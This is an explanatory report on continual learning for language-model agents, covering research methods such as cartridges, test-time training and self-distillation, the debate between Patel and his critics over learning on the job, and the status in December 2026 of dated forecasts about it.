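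The solution was to divide the text into chunks and have the model write conversations with itself about each one. Training then adjusts the cartridge until the model's next-token probabilities in these conversations match those it would give with the text in view. On tests with texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, cartridges matched the quality of ordinary context while using 38.6 times less memory on average. At that ratio, the 82 GB of keys and values in the earlier 250,000-token example would shrink to about 2 GB.

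One of the texts was a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. The book was too long for the context window of the model, a Llama with 8 billion weights. With a cartridge trained on the whole book, the model scored 11 points higher at translating Kalamang into English than it did with the book's first 130,000 tokens in context. The score measures how closely the characters in a translation match those in a reference translation.

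Cartridges avoid catastrophic forgetting in the model itself, since removing one restores the original model exactly. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that several could be loaded together without further training, so a company might keep one for each client. But each cartridge takes a separate round of training, so they suit a fixed body of text that many people ask about. A cartridge for a client file that changes every day would need to be retrained often or supplemented with ordinary notes.

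### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training updates a model's weights as it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, give a model a short attention window of 8,000 tokens and rely on its weights to carry information from further back. After every thousand tokens, the software takes one step of gradient descent on how well the model predicted them:

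Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η (1/b) Σₜ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁).

Here Wᵢ stands for the changeable weights after batch i, b for the number of tokens in the batch, η for the step size and ℓₜ for the loss on token t. With batches of about 1,000 tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 updates. Only weights in the last quarter of the network change, and that quarter also has extra fixed layers to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

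An ordinary model benefits little from such updates because its weights were not trained for them. The researchers therefore simulate the updates during training. They run them on each training text, measure the average loss along the way, and adjust the starting weights W₀ to lower it, so that a few steps of gradient descent improve the model as much as possible. In a small experiment without attention, updating a conventionally trained model barely helped, while a model trained this way did almost as well as one with full attention.

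Their largest model had 3 billion weights. At a length of 128,000 tokens, it predicted text slightly better than a comparable model with full attention and processed it 2.7 times as fast, but it was far worse at finding exact details. When the researchers hid a number in a text of that length, the model with full attention retrieved it 99% of the time and theirs 6%. A model with the same short attention window and no weight updates retrieved it 7% of the time, so updating the weights while reading had not helped.

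Tandon and colleagues expected something like this, since their method compresses what it reads and drops details that seem irrelevant. They compare it to a student who learns from a lecture without remembering the teacher's first word. An assistant trained this way might learn a firm's writing style but forget a client's account number.

Google's Titans and Nested Learning also change weights during use, but with a different training objective. In each layer that learns, a small network g learns to produce a token's value from its key by reducing ‖g(key; W) − value‖². Tandon and colleagues tested a closely related design, which predicted text less well than their own method and found the hidden number 1% of the time at 128,000 tokens. In mid-2025, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote that designs like Titans had to be trained from scratch, had not been validated in large models and did not match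 attention on tasks that depend on recall.

The model in these experiments doesn't yet learn on the job, because it starts each new text from the same W₀ and loses what it learned from the previous one. A company could save the changed weights instead, but the 128K tests don't show what would happen to them after hundreds of texts. Training is also slower than with full attention, taking 3.4 times as long on the 8,000-token texts that make up most of pretraining.

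### How far the tests are from months of work

Of these tests, the memory-slot experiment, with its thousand facts, is the closest to a long period of use. An assistant that received ten corrections a day would take 100 working days to collect a thousand. But the trivia facts are independent and none replaces an earlier one, whereas corrections at work often conflict, have exceptions or go out of date, and an assistant must apply them in the middle of a larger task.

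The other sequences are much shorter, with eight passages for SEAL and three skills for self-distillation. They also test narrow kinds of learning, whereas an assistant might have to learn about a new client, a change in tax rules and a better way to lay out a spreadsheet in the same week.

The largest model in any of these weight-training experiments had 14 billion weights, about 200 times fewer than Kimi K3. Results at that size could be better or worse. Large pretrained models often forget less, and self-distillation worked better as models grew, but a large model also has more abilities to damage and costs more to check.

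### What weights can learn that context cannot

Some of what people learn at work is hard to write down in notes. Lin and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that should improve with experience. They doubt that retrieving records of its old mistakes would be enough, because it is hard to know which record will help with a new problem. However, their experiments tested only the learning of facts, and they accept that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today.

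*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests this question more directly. It argues that the need to change the weights depends on how the world changes, for example whether a model meets a new subject, an old fact becomes false or a trend slowly shifts. It compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two methods, ACE and GEPA, change only text. ACE keeps a playbook, and GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions. Four others train all the weights, and the remaining two are cartridges and a form of test-time training.

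In the first experiment, the model trained on using software tools, then on questions about company finances, and then on biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. Only the method the paper calls SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three subjects. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues' method of the same name, it uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, without a demonstration, which makes it closer to a penalty for moving away from old behaviour. Cartridges and test-time training did little to teach the new subjects.

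This is weaker evidence against keeping experience in context than it seems. Each text-based method had to carry a single prompt or playbook from one subject to the next, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A developer could save the finance instructions and reload them for finance questions, as Cheng and colleagues' coding agent did with its skills. Text is much easier to split into separate files than a shared set of weights.

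The second experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. At first, several methods seemed to damage knowledge of facts that had stayed the same, a failure the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". For SDFT, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. But many of the supposed changes were only formatting edits, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. When the experiment was repeated with cleaner data and partial credit, most of the damage and most of the learning disappeared. The two best methods, based on reinforcement learning or preferences between answers, scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, against 0.17 without training. None of the eight methods looked facts up in a current copy of Wikipedia, which would be the obvious approach.

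The case for training the weights is stronger when patterns are weak and spread over many examples. In the third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. No single report is very informative, so the model would have to combine small clues from hundreds of them to learn anything useful. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from around chance to about 62%, while GEPA, ACE and one form of reinforcement learning did worse.

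The result fits the argument, but it rests on too little data to be reliable. Training used the reports up to 2019, which left only one later year for testing, with 50 reports. Guessing on 50 reports has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so 62% is less than two standard errors above chance. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning struggled because the rewards were so noisy, so training the weights does not guarantee that a model will learn a weak pattern.

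The last experiment gave agents chains of linked tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model could not complete any chain longer than one step. After fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger agent, it completed 40.0% of the three-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step chains.

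Training clearly gave the smaller model a new ability. Notes might have done the same, but the experiment didn't test this because the researchers gave the playbook to a different model. The smaller model learned from successful long chains supplied by a stronger agent, because it had none of its own.

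## Whether the lack of learning on the job holds agents back

Agents can learn from experience to some extent, through notes or through their weights, but it is a separate question how much of a job depends on such learning. The best-known argument that a great deal depends on it comes from Dwarkesh Patel's June 2025 essay. Patel (2025) had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more building language-model tools for his podcast, for example to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, which are simple, self-contained and involve only text, and still hired people for them. His argument runs roughly like this:

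1. Human workers are valuable mainly because they build up context and correct their own mistakes over months.
2. Prompts, notes and summaries can't give a language model this ability.
3. More scaling of current methods won't provide it either, at least not soon.
4. Without it, AI agents will not replace most white-collar workers.

### What makes employees valuable

Patel gives his own video editors as an example. They became very good by noticing small things, thinking about what he and the audience liked, and improving how they worked from day to day. Nobody had to design practice exercises for each part of their job. He wrote that a model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but that a user has no way to give it general feedback and see it improve.

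In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but thought something else limited models in most useful tasks. He wrote that in software engineering, agents working alone could not match people given only three hours, usually because the agents got confused or managed the work badly. People can't build up months of context in three hours, so a lack of learning could hardly explain that failure. He allowed that a lack of learning might be the main limit on Patel's podcast tasks.

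That example is now dated. A year later, Patel wrote in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that models were solving increasingly ambitious problems over longer periods. As other weaknesses shrink, a lack of learning may matter more. Suppose an assistant gets 10 out of 100 invoices wrong, six because it misreads scanned tables and four because it doesn't know the firm's rules. Greenblatt would be right that learning is not the main problem. But once a better model can read the tables, all four remaining errors will come from not knowing the rules.

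Others in the field also saw several weaknesses. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel in an October 2025 interview that agents could not yet do an employee's work because they lacked intelligence, handled images and sound poorly, could not use a computer well and had no continual learning. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, of Anthropic, told Patel that unreliable computer use was one of the things holding back deployment. Patel replied that his transcript tasks needed no computer use, but he still gave them to people because he couldn't help a model get better at them.

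The premise is therefore plausible for jobs like editing a podcast, but Patel generalised from a small business he knew well. How far it holds for other jobs depends on how much of the job is specific to one employer and how much of that an agent could get by reading.

### Whether notes can replace practice

Patel compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel added that even an endless line of beginners, each writing notes for the next, could never produce a text that lets a newcomer play well on the first try.

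The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), thought the comparison left out most of what a developer can do. A model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, look up millions more, write programs to help itself and hand parts of the work to other copies. The developer can also restart the same "student" from the same state as often as necessary.

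Mowshowitz also suggested remedies for two of Patel's complaints. To keep a model from losing Patel's writing style between sessions, he proposed starting each session with paragraphs that Patel had rewritten. To stop a coding assistant from undoing earlier improvements, he proposed writing the reason for each in a comment next to the code. He had not tested this, but programmers already leave such comments for each other.

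The saxophone is also an extreme case, because much of the skill is physical and hard to put into words. A language model asked to edit a transcript, unlike a beginner, can already write in many styles, so the notes only have to specify which one to use. Tests of agents with notes or long histories support a middle position, since experience usually improves their work but leaves them well short of a perfect score.

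Amodei replied more directly in the February 2026 interview that a programmer who joins a company may take six months to understand its code, whereas a model can read the code into its context window and start work. He heard few complaints that Claude Code lacked a colleague's familiarity with a codebase, and some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code. Amodei has a commercial interest in Claude Code, but his explanation can be judged separately. If the files contain everything a new employee would have learned, an agent that can read them all has less need to remember its earlier work.

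Patel answered that code is an unusually complete external memory and that few other jobs have one like it. He also brought up a 2025 study of experienced developers working on projects they knew well. They felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. These developers had the familiarity that the models lacked, so the result fits Patel's view, but it doesn't show that missing context caused the slowdown. Amodei thought coding models were speeding up work by 15–20% by February 2026, up from about 5% six months earlier.

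### How much experience fits in a context window

Patel later discussed the suggestion that a model could keep six months of work in its context window. The amount of text can be estimated from his assumption, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, six months of 40-hour weeks, or about 1,040 hours, would produce 2.1 million words. At three words to every four tokens, that is 2.8 million tokens, which would fill about three context windows of a million tokens each. The keys and values for that text would take up about 0.9 terabytes in the earlier example of a model that stores 0.33 MB per token.

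This is a lot for one user, but it is feasible. Video is much harder. Patel estimates that an hour of video is around a million tokens, so an editor who watched footage for all 1,040 hours would take in about a billion tokens, which would need around 340 terabytes. A long context window is therefore a more realistic substitute for experience when that experience is mostly words.

Patel thinks that such growing stores are the wrong approach in any case. He compares two ways in which Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, holds information. Its weights take up 16 bits each and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights hold at most

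70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per training token.

By contrast, each token in the context window adds about 320 kilobytes of keys and values, or about 35 million times as much. Patel thinks that people learn by compressing their experience into intuitions, and that this compression helps them generalise. He points to people who have an extraordinary memory for random tables or nonsense syllables but have trouble with abstractions.

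The ratio measures how much storage long contexts need, which doesn't show that models learn little from them. The comparison with human memory is also weak evidence, because neural networks are built differently from brains. But the storage needed is an obstacle to keeping years of work in context, and an agent would have to select or compress what it keeps.

### Which jobs resemble programming

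A code repository contains the entire current product, a history of changes to it and often tests that show within minutes whether a new change has broken something. Bookkeeping is similar in some ways, since the firm with the order-number rule has a ledger and a folder of old invoices. An agent could work out an old rule from last year's invoices, but if the manager introduced the rule on Monday, the agent needs a record of that instruction. Contract review, insurance claims and much customer support probably leave similar records, though the files may show what the staff decided but not why.

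Video editing is less like programming. Amodei suggested that an agent could study Patel's earlier interviews, read what viewers said about them, look through the edit history and question the staff. The agent would learn a good deal this way, but an edit history might show that an editor cut a digression without showing that she would have kept it for a different guest. The agent would have to infer her taste from many examples or ask her, and she may not be able to explain it.

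Some knowledge is hardly written down. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging from slides whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, that the biologist's job contains many such small tasks, and that training a model separately for each would cost more than it saved. A person learns them from a colleague's explanations and a little practice.

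Programming is also easier to practise than most jobs. Patel calls a task "grindable" if a developer can run it many times in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to identical copies of a program. They can't all try the same purchase on Amazon, which would detect and block them, so developers have to build imitation websites. Nobody can replay an election or the founding of a company a thousand times, and each attempt takes months or years. Agents may therefore have improved quickly at programming for reasons that don't apply to other work.

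Employers can make other jobs more like programming by recording decisions and the reasons for them, so that an agent can learn more of the work by reading. This takes effort, and staff may object to having their conversations recorded.

### Whether the gap is one of degree

Nathan Lambert replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (August 2025) that researchers only had to keep scaling their systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". He presumably meant that the results would be indistinguishable, because he also wrote that language models would never continually learn in the same way as humans. He compared the remaining work to turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737, rather than building a bird. He pointed out that models already pick up subtle context very quickly and that ChatGPT's memory had become much more useful to him.

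This is more a forecast than an explanation. Better use of context would help an agent learn from the information its scaffolding provides, but Lambert's examples don't show that this would add up to six months of improvement in a job.

Greenblatt gave a more specific reason to think that existing methods could work. He suspects that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Current models do this worse than people because they judge their own work less reliably, especially when training rewards them for getting a good verdict, and because they learn less from each example. Greenblatt thinks these are differences of degree and that AI is improving on both counts. Kongsilp trained small models on their own judgements, and they improved at first and then got worse, which illustrates the first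 weakness.

By 2026 Patel was putting most weight on the second. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 20 trillion is 100,000 times as many. He also argues that larger models could not close this gap, using a formula that researchers have fitted to the results of pretraining:

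L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. In the Chinchilla study, α was about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

When a developer divides computation optimally between model size and data, the size term, A/N^α, is β/α ≈ 0.82 times the data term, B/D^β. An infinitely large network would reduce the size term to zero, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its original value without raising the loss. Because the data term is proportional to D^−0.28, the developer could then use 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to a factor of ten, which is tiny compared with the gap between models and people.

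The calculation is sound, but it applies to training a network from scratch. An assistant that learns a firm's rules has already been pretrained and can follow a new rule after reading it once. Patel accepts that models learn efficiently from context, but claims that they lose this efficiency when a developer trains the lesson into the weights. His example is Cursor's Tab model, which learns one general objective from all its users instead of something different for each.

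But he also describes two ways around the problem: self-distillation and a much more speculative one he calls "dreaming", in which an agent would build simulations of the work it had seen and practise in them. A program called EfficientZero already does something like this with Atari games. Patel thinks that after two hours with a new game it would probably beat a human beginner who had played for as long, because it imagines dozens of games for each step it takes in the real one. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. Still, a model that needs many examples could partly meet that need by generating its own, so Patel's position had moved closer to Greenblatt's.

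Greenblatt also doubts that AI has to match people at learning before it can do their work. He estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and he expected developers to use 10²⁷ in a single training run soon, or about 3,300 times as many. A system that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computation would therefore be vastly superhuman after one run. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people, because it can use far more data and computation and share the results among all its copies.

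### Whether a model can learn how to keep learning

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating people who have it. He gives the example of a program that starts with random weights and gets better at the video game Breakout through a million steps of reinforcement learning. A developer trains a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout this period, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes expects the transformer to copy the kinds of play it has seen, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves and discover strategies outside its training data, as the original program might.

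The original program improves because each step changes its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only its activations. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by discovering the learning rule and running it. But he thinks the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out.

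Byrnes applies the same idea to a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra. He predicts that the model could not solve difficult new problems in the subject even if a developer put several textbooks on it in the context window. Each idea in the textbooks depends on others (eigenvectors on matrix multiplication, for instance), and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to work all of this out for each token.

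Critics reply that a model can write down an explanation of one idea and then read it while working on the next, so the number of steps isn't fixed. Reinforcement learning could also train it to write useful explanations. Byrnes thinks such notes would only add to the textbook that the model has to understand from the beginning at every token. Nobody had run the experiment when he made the prediction.

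Even if Byrnes is right, his argument has limited force for ordinary office work. He allows that learning from context can imitate a small number of weight updates. His main concern is the learning that turns a 15-year-old into a world expert over 20 years, or lets a sealed-off community of geniuses invent new sciences. A bookkeeper in a new job mostly applies familiar ideas to unfamiliar facts. Byrnes also says he isn't claiming that language models can't scale to superintelligence. In addition, developers train today's agents by reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

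Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects language models more broadly. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel summarised Sutton's view that no amount of scaling will make language models learn on the job. On this view, AI needs a new architecture, which will let an agent learn as it goes without a separate training phase. Sutton's famous essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that methods that exploit more computation eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. He told Patel that language models do both, in a passage quoted in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026).

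Sutton does not think forgetting is the obstacle. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method that keeps resetting a few little-used units. He argues for continual learning because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximate picture of it always needs updating. This is a good reason to expect that training before release will never cover everything an employee needs to know. But it does not by itself show that the updates have to be in the weights, since a note can also correct an outdated belief.

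Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel on continual learning in November 2025, according to Transformer. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a new age of research to follow. He also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Poor generalization is a different problem from a lack of memory, and better storage wouldn't help with it. An assistant might save the rule about order numbers and apply it to every invoice, but fail to see that it also applies to a credit note.

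### What the training environments suggest

In December 2025 Patel argued that AI companies' spending showed that models were not close to learning on the job. The companies were paying for environments in which models practised particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse with every piece of software they might use. He wrote that this work is pointless if models will soon learn such things for themselves, and that general AI is not imminent if they won't.

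One reply is that teaching a common skill once, before release, is more efficient than having every copy relearn it for each customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other widely used tools, but says it doesn't help with skills that only one company needs, like recognising macrophages on one laboratory's slides.

Amodei answered that Anthropic hopes practising a wide range of tasks in the environments will give models a general ability to handle new ones, and that it does not aim to cover every skill. He compared this approach to the change in training data between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 had learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised badly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things that nobody had specifically taught it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices.

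Patel doubts that this will go far enough. He noted Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, and wondered how training on office tasks could then prepare an agent to build a business. He admitted that he might be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was explaining a technical problem with context length, and his remark is weak evidence about whether skill at one kind of work carries over to another.

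A third reply is that the environments will help create an automated AI researcher, which will then invent a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for decades without success. He adds that a company with this plan wouldn't need to teach its models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides.

But a company may do so because customers will pay for good slides now. It may also expect partial progress, with agents that learn some things from use but still benefit from preparation, much as a new doctor learns on the job after years of medical school. And because nobody knows when a better method will arrive, paying for skills in the meantime is a sensible precaution. The spending is therefore evidence that AI companies don't count on human-like learning very soon, but it is weaker evidence about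 whether they are right, or whether their agents need such learning to do useful work.

### Whether jobs depend on it

Patel estimated that existing AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar jobs, and he thought more training data would hardly change that estimate without progress in continual learning. Greenblatt also doubted that AI would automate most white-collar work without further progress, but he didn't think the progress had to be in continual learning.

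Mowshowitz disagreed with the conclusion more strongly. He expected companies to reorganise work around what models can do instead of giving up because a model can't fill a job designed for a human. He also thought Patel underestimated how much companies and society spend on training people. Some employees cost their employer more than they bring in for years, and an American doctor completes college, four years of medical school and several years of residency. Few companies had put that much effort into preparing an AI system for one role, but Mowshowitz expected it to become worthwhile whether or not AI progress slowed.

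Agents that can't learn like employees could still replace many of them without doing anyone's whole job. Suppose five people each spend a fifth of their time on decisions that require long experience of the firm, and agents can do the rest. One experienced person could then make all the decisions, and the firm would need four fewer employees. In practice, the decisions may be hard to separate from the routine work, and demand may grow as output gets cheaper. Patel thinks AI could increase the demand for software engineers.

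In June 2026 Patel accepted part of this. He wrote that developers can train models on common tasks, and that the growth in AI companies' revenue suggests this is enormously valuable. How often a worker faces problems that nobody could have prepared for depends on the job, but he still thought software engineers met them every day. His position is more moderate than the claim that most white-collar work is safe until models learn on the job.

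Amodei thinks AI companies could earn trillions of dollars a year without continual learning. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between 9 and 10 billion dollars in 2025. That was only about 0.02% of the more than 50 trillion dollars in wages that Patel says people earn each year. Amodei attributed part of the gap to slow adoption, because large companies have to get new software through legal, security and compliance reviews and then explain it to their staff.

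Patel calls this explanation "cope". He argues that companies hire strangers all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky, and that an AI worker as capable as a person would be easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already done the job well. Byrnes makes a similar point about skilled immigrants, who find work in a new economy without waiting decades for it to adapt.

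Comparing start-ups with large companies could help settle this. Amodei said that start-ups adopt new tools many months earlier. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, the fastest start-ups should already be using agents for whole jobs that large companies still give to people. If those start-ups also keep hiring people for these jobs, the agents probably lack something, though not necessarily the ability to learn.

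### Disputes about facts and about words

Some of these disagreements are partly about what counts as continual learning. Byrnes reserves the term for systems that can keep building new concepts indefinitely, so a database of notes doesn't qualify. Patel defined it in 2026 as updating a model's weights from its use after release. Amodei describes in-context learning as a weaker and shorter version of what people do on the job. Lambert says that language model systems will "of course" learn continually, though not like humans. If an assistant uses a saved note to get an invoice right, Lambert and Byrnes can agree on what it did but disagree on whether to call it continual learning.

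The term "AGI" causes similar confusion. Lambert thinks AGI already exists, whereas in December 2025 Patel suggested defining it as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. They can't agree on whether continual learning is a bottleneck to AGI while they use the term so differently.

Even if everyone used the same words, Patel and Amodei would still disagree about how much an employee learns that an agent could not get from the company's files. They would also disagree about how well training on simulated tasks prepares a model for work that nobody has simulated, which Patel calls an open empirical question.

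Patel asked Amodei when Patel would have no preference between a human editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI with the same experience. A company could test this by giving an agent and a new employee the same files, feedback and access to colleagues, then comparing their work in the first and sixth months. The company would have to use the same model throughout, or it might mistake the benefit of a new release for learning on the job.

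## Forecasts about learning on the job and how they stand in December 2026

Several people who disagree about learning on the job have given dates for their forecasts, ranging from 2026 to about 2035. Some of the forecasts describe different achievements, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Patel made three forecasts in his June 2025 essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, replied in the comments with his own date. Karpathy gave his forecast in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and Amodei gave Patel his in February 2026. Transformer quotes a forecast by Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who also gave predictions for 2026 on the podcast No Priors.

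| Forecaster and date | Wording | What would count as success | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Trenton Bricken, paraphrased by Patel, 2025 | "reliable computer use agents by the end of next year" | An agent does a user's taxes, asking only about doubtful cases | Pending until 31 December 2026 |
| Douglas, in Transformer, for 2026 | "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" | Not defined | Too vague, and about to miss if it means learning like an employee |
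| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | "a good chance that in the next year or two, we also solve that" | A single model learns on the job | Pending until February 2028 |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | "one to two years, maybe one to three years" | After six months with each, Patel has no preference between a human video editor and an AI | Pending until February 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, replying to Patel, June 2025 | "I'm at 50% by end of 2028" | The same learning that Patel expects by 2032 | Pending |
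| Patel, June 2025, even odds by 2028 | "AI can do taxes end-to-end for my small business" | Work as good as a competent manager's after a week | Pending |
| Patel, June 2025, even odds by 2032 | "AI learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" | This holds for any white-collar work | Pending |
| Karpathy to Patel, October 2025 | "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues" | An agent can work like an employee or intern | Pending until about 2035 |
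| Patel, June 2025 | "<25% of white collar employment goes away" | AI progress stops in 2025 and employers adopt what exists | Untestable, because progress continued |

Four of these forecasts give even odds, including what Amodei called a 50/50 hunch about the video editor. A single result can't refute such a forecast. One common scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When p is 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

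The penalty can still distinguish Patel's forecast from Kokotajlo's, because they give different probabilities for the same event. Suppose Patel gives humanlike learning a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and Kokotajlo gives it 50%. Patel's penalty is 0.64 if it arrives by then and 0.04 if it doesn't, while Kokotajlo's is 0.25 either way.

### Forecasts due in 2026

Douglas didn't say who would have to find the solution satisfying. ChatGPT already had a memory in 2025, so he presumably meant more than saved notes. If he meant that an assistant would learn a job much as a new employee does, no leading assistant appeared to do so by early December 2026. But agents got better at using their notes during the year, and Cursor was retraining a shared model on its users' reactions every few hours, so a generous judge could call the forecast half right.

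The tax forecast is more concrete. The agent would search a user's email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses and file the return. Patel expected a similar agent to arrive two years later, partly because developers had little recorded data of people using computers to train on. Neither forecast really tests learning on the job, because an agent could complete a return from the documents it finds without having worked for the firm before.

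In December 2025 Patel added that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. Cursor's retraining fits the prediction of real progress, though Cursor calls it real-time reinforcement learning. Patel did not expect the problem to be solved all at once. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving. If he is right, any forecast that continual learning will be "solved" by some date will be hard to score.

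### Forecasts for 2027 and later

According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". When he gave his dates six months later, he mentioned a longer context window as one solution, which he considers a matter of engineering. Patel counts only changes to the weights as continual learning. If Anthropic released a model in 2027 that could keep six months of work in its context, Amodei could say his forecast had come true, and Patel could disagree.

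The video-editor test avoids this dispute because it depends only on which worker Patel would rather keep. But the test takes months, so the AI would have had to start work by August 2026 to give a result by February 2027, the earliest date in Amodei's range.

One of Amodei's earlier forecasts shows why it helps to test models on the work itself. In 2023 he predicted that within three years, an hour's conversation with a model would be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had happened, but he had assumed that such a model could also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't.

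Kokotajlo's forecast for learning on the job depends on his forecast for AI programmers, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. In 2025 he predicted a superhuman AI programmer in early 2028 and flexible learning on the job later that year. His group has since revised its estimates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. By his reasoning, learning on the job would have arrived around 2030 under the late-2029 date, and would arrive around the end of 2028 under the new one. In its next update, the AI Futures Project (2026) shortened its timelines slightly again.

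Greenblatt is less confident about the first step. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

Kokotajlo also mentioned weekly and then daily fine-tuning on data from real jobs. He was describing the plot of *AI 2027*, in which a clumsy version appears in early 2027 and better ones by the middle of the year. Cursor already retrains its model more than once a day, but it gives every user the same model, so it doesn't fulfill his forecast.

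Karpathy's ten-year estimate covers several faults, including weak computer use, a lack of intelligence and a lack of continual learning. When Patel asked why ten years, he said it was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He soon changed his mind about part of the list. The Decoder reports his view that coding agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, two months after the interview. He thought their intelligence was now ahead of the tools and working practices around them. This makes a decade look long for coding agents, but it is little evidence of how soon they will learn on the job.

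Patel has kept roughly to his original date. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, a range that includes 2032. In August 2026 he still wrote about it as a future development, and described effects that might be better evidence of its arrival than a company's announcement. A programmer can now start a project with one company's agent and finish it with another's, but if the agent had spent months learning the project, switching would be like firing an experienced employee and training a replacement. He also expects AI companies to subsidise customers who let models learn from their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

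### What laboratories have announced

In July 2026, a transcript that DeepSeek hadn't meant to publish appeared online. It recorded a long meeting in May between investors and the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who described AI progress as a staircase. The step for 2025 was reasoning in words before answering, and the step for 2026 was agents. He expected continual learning to come next, followed by AI that develops its own successors, and then robots.

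Ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a Chinese collection of Liang Wenfeng's remarks, includes an argument close to Patel's. Liang says people keep learning, whereas an AI needs someone to supply all the context for a task. He considers that almost impossible, and concludes that AI can't replace employees and that a model without continual learning won't deserve to be called the next generation.

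Investors asked him twice when the problem would be solved, and he gave no date. He said, according to a translation by the consultancy Momentum Works (2026), that nobody has found a method that really works, although DeepSeek has many promising ideas. He compared the research to a lucky dip because it needs few chips and no full-time team. Meanwhile, about half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data.

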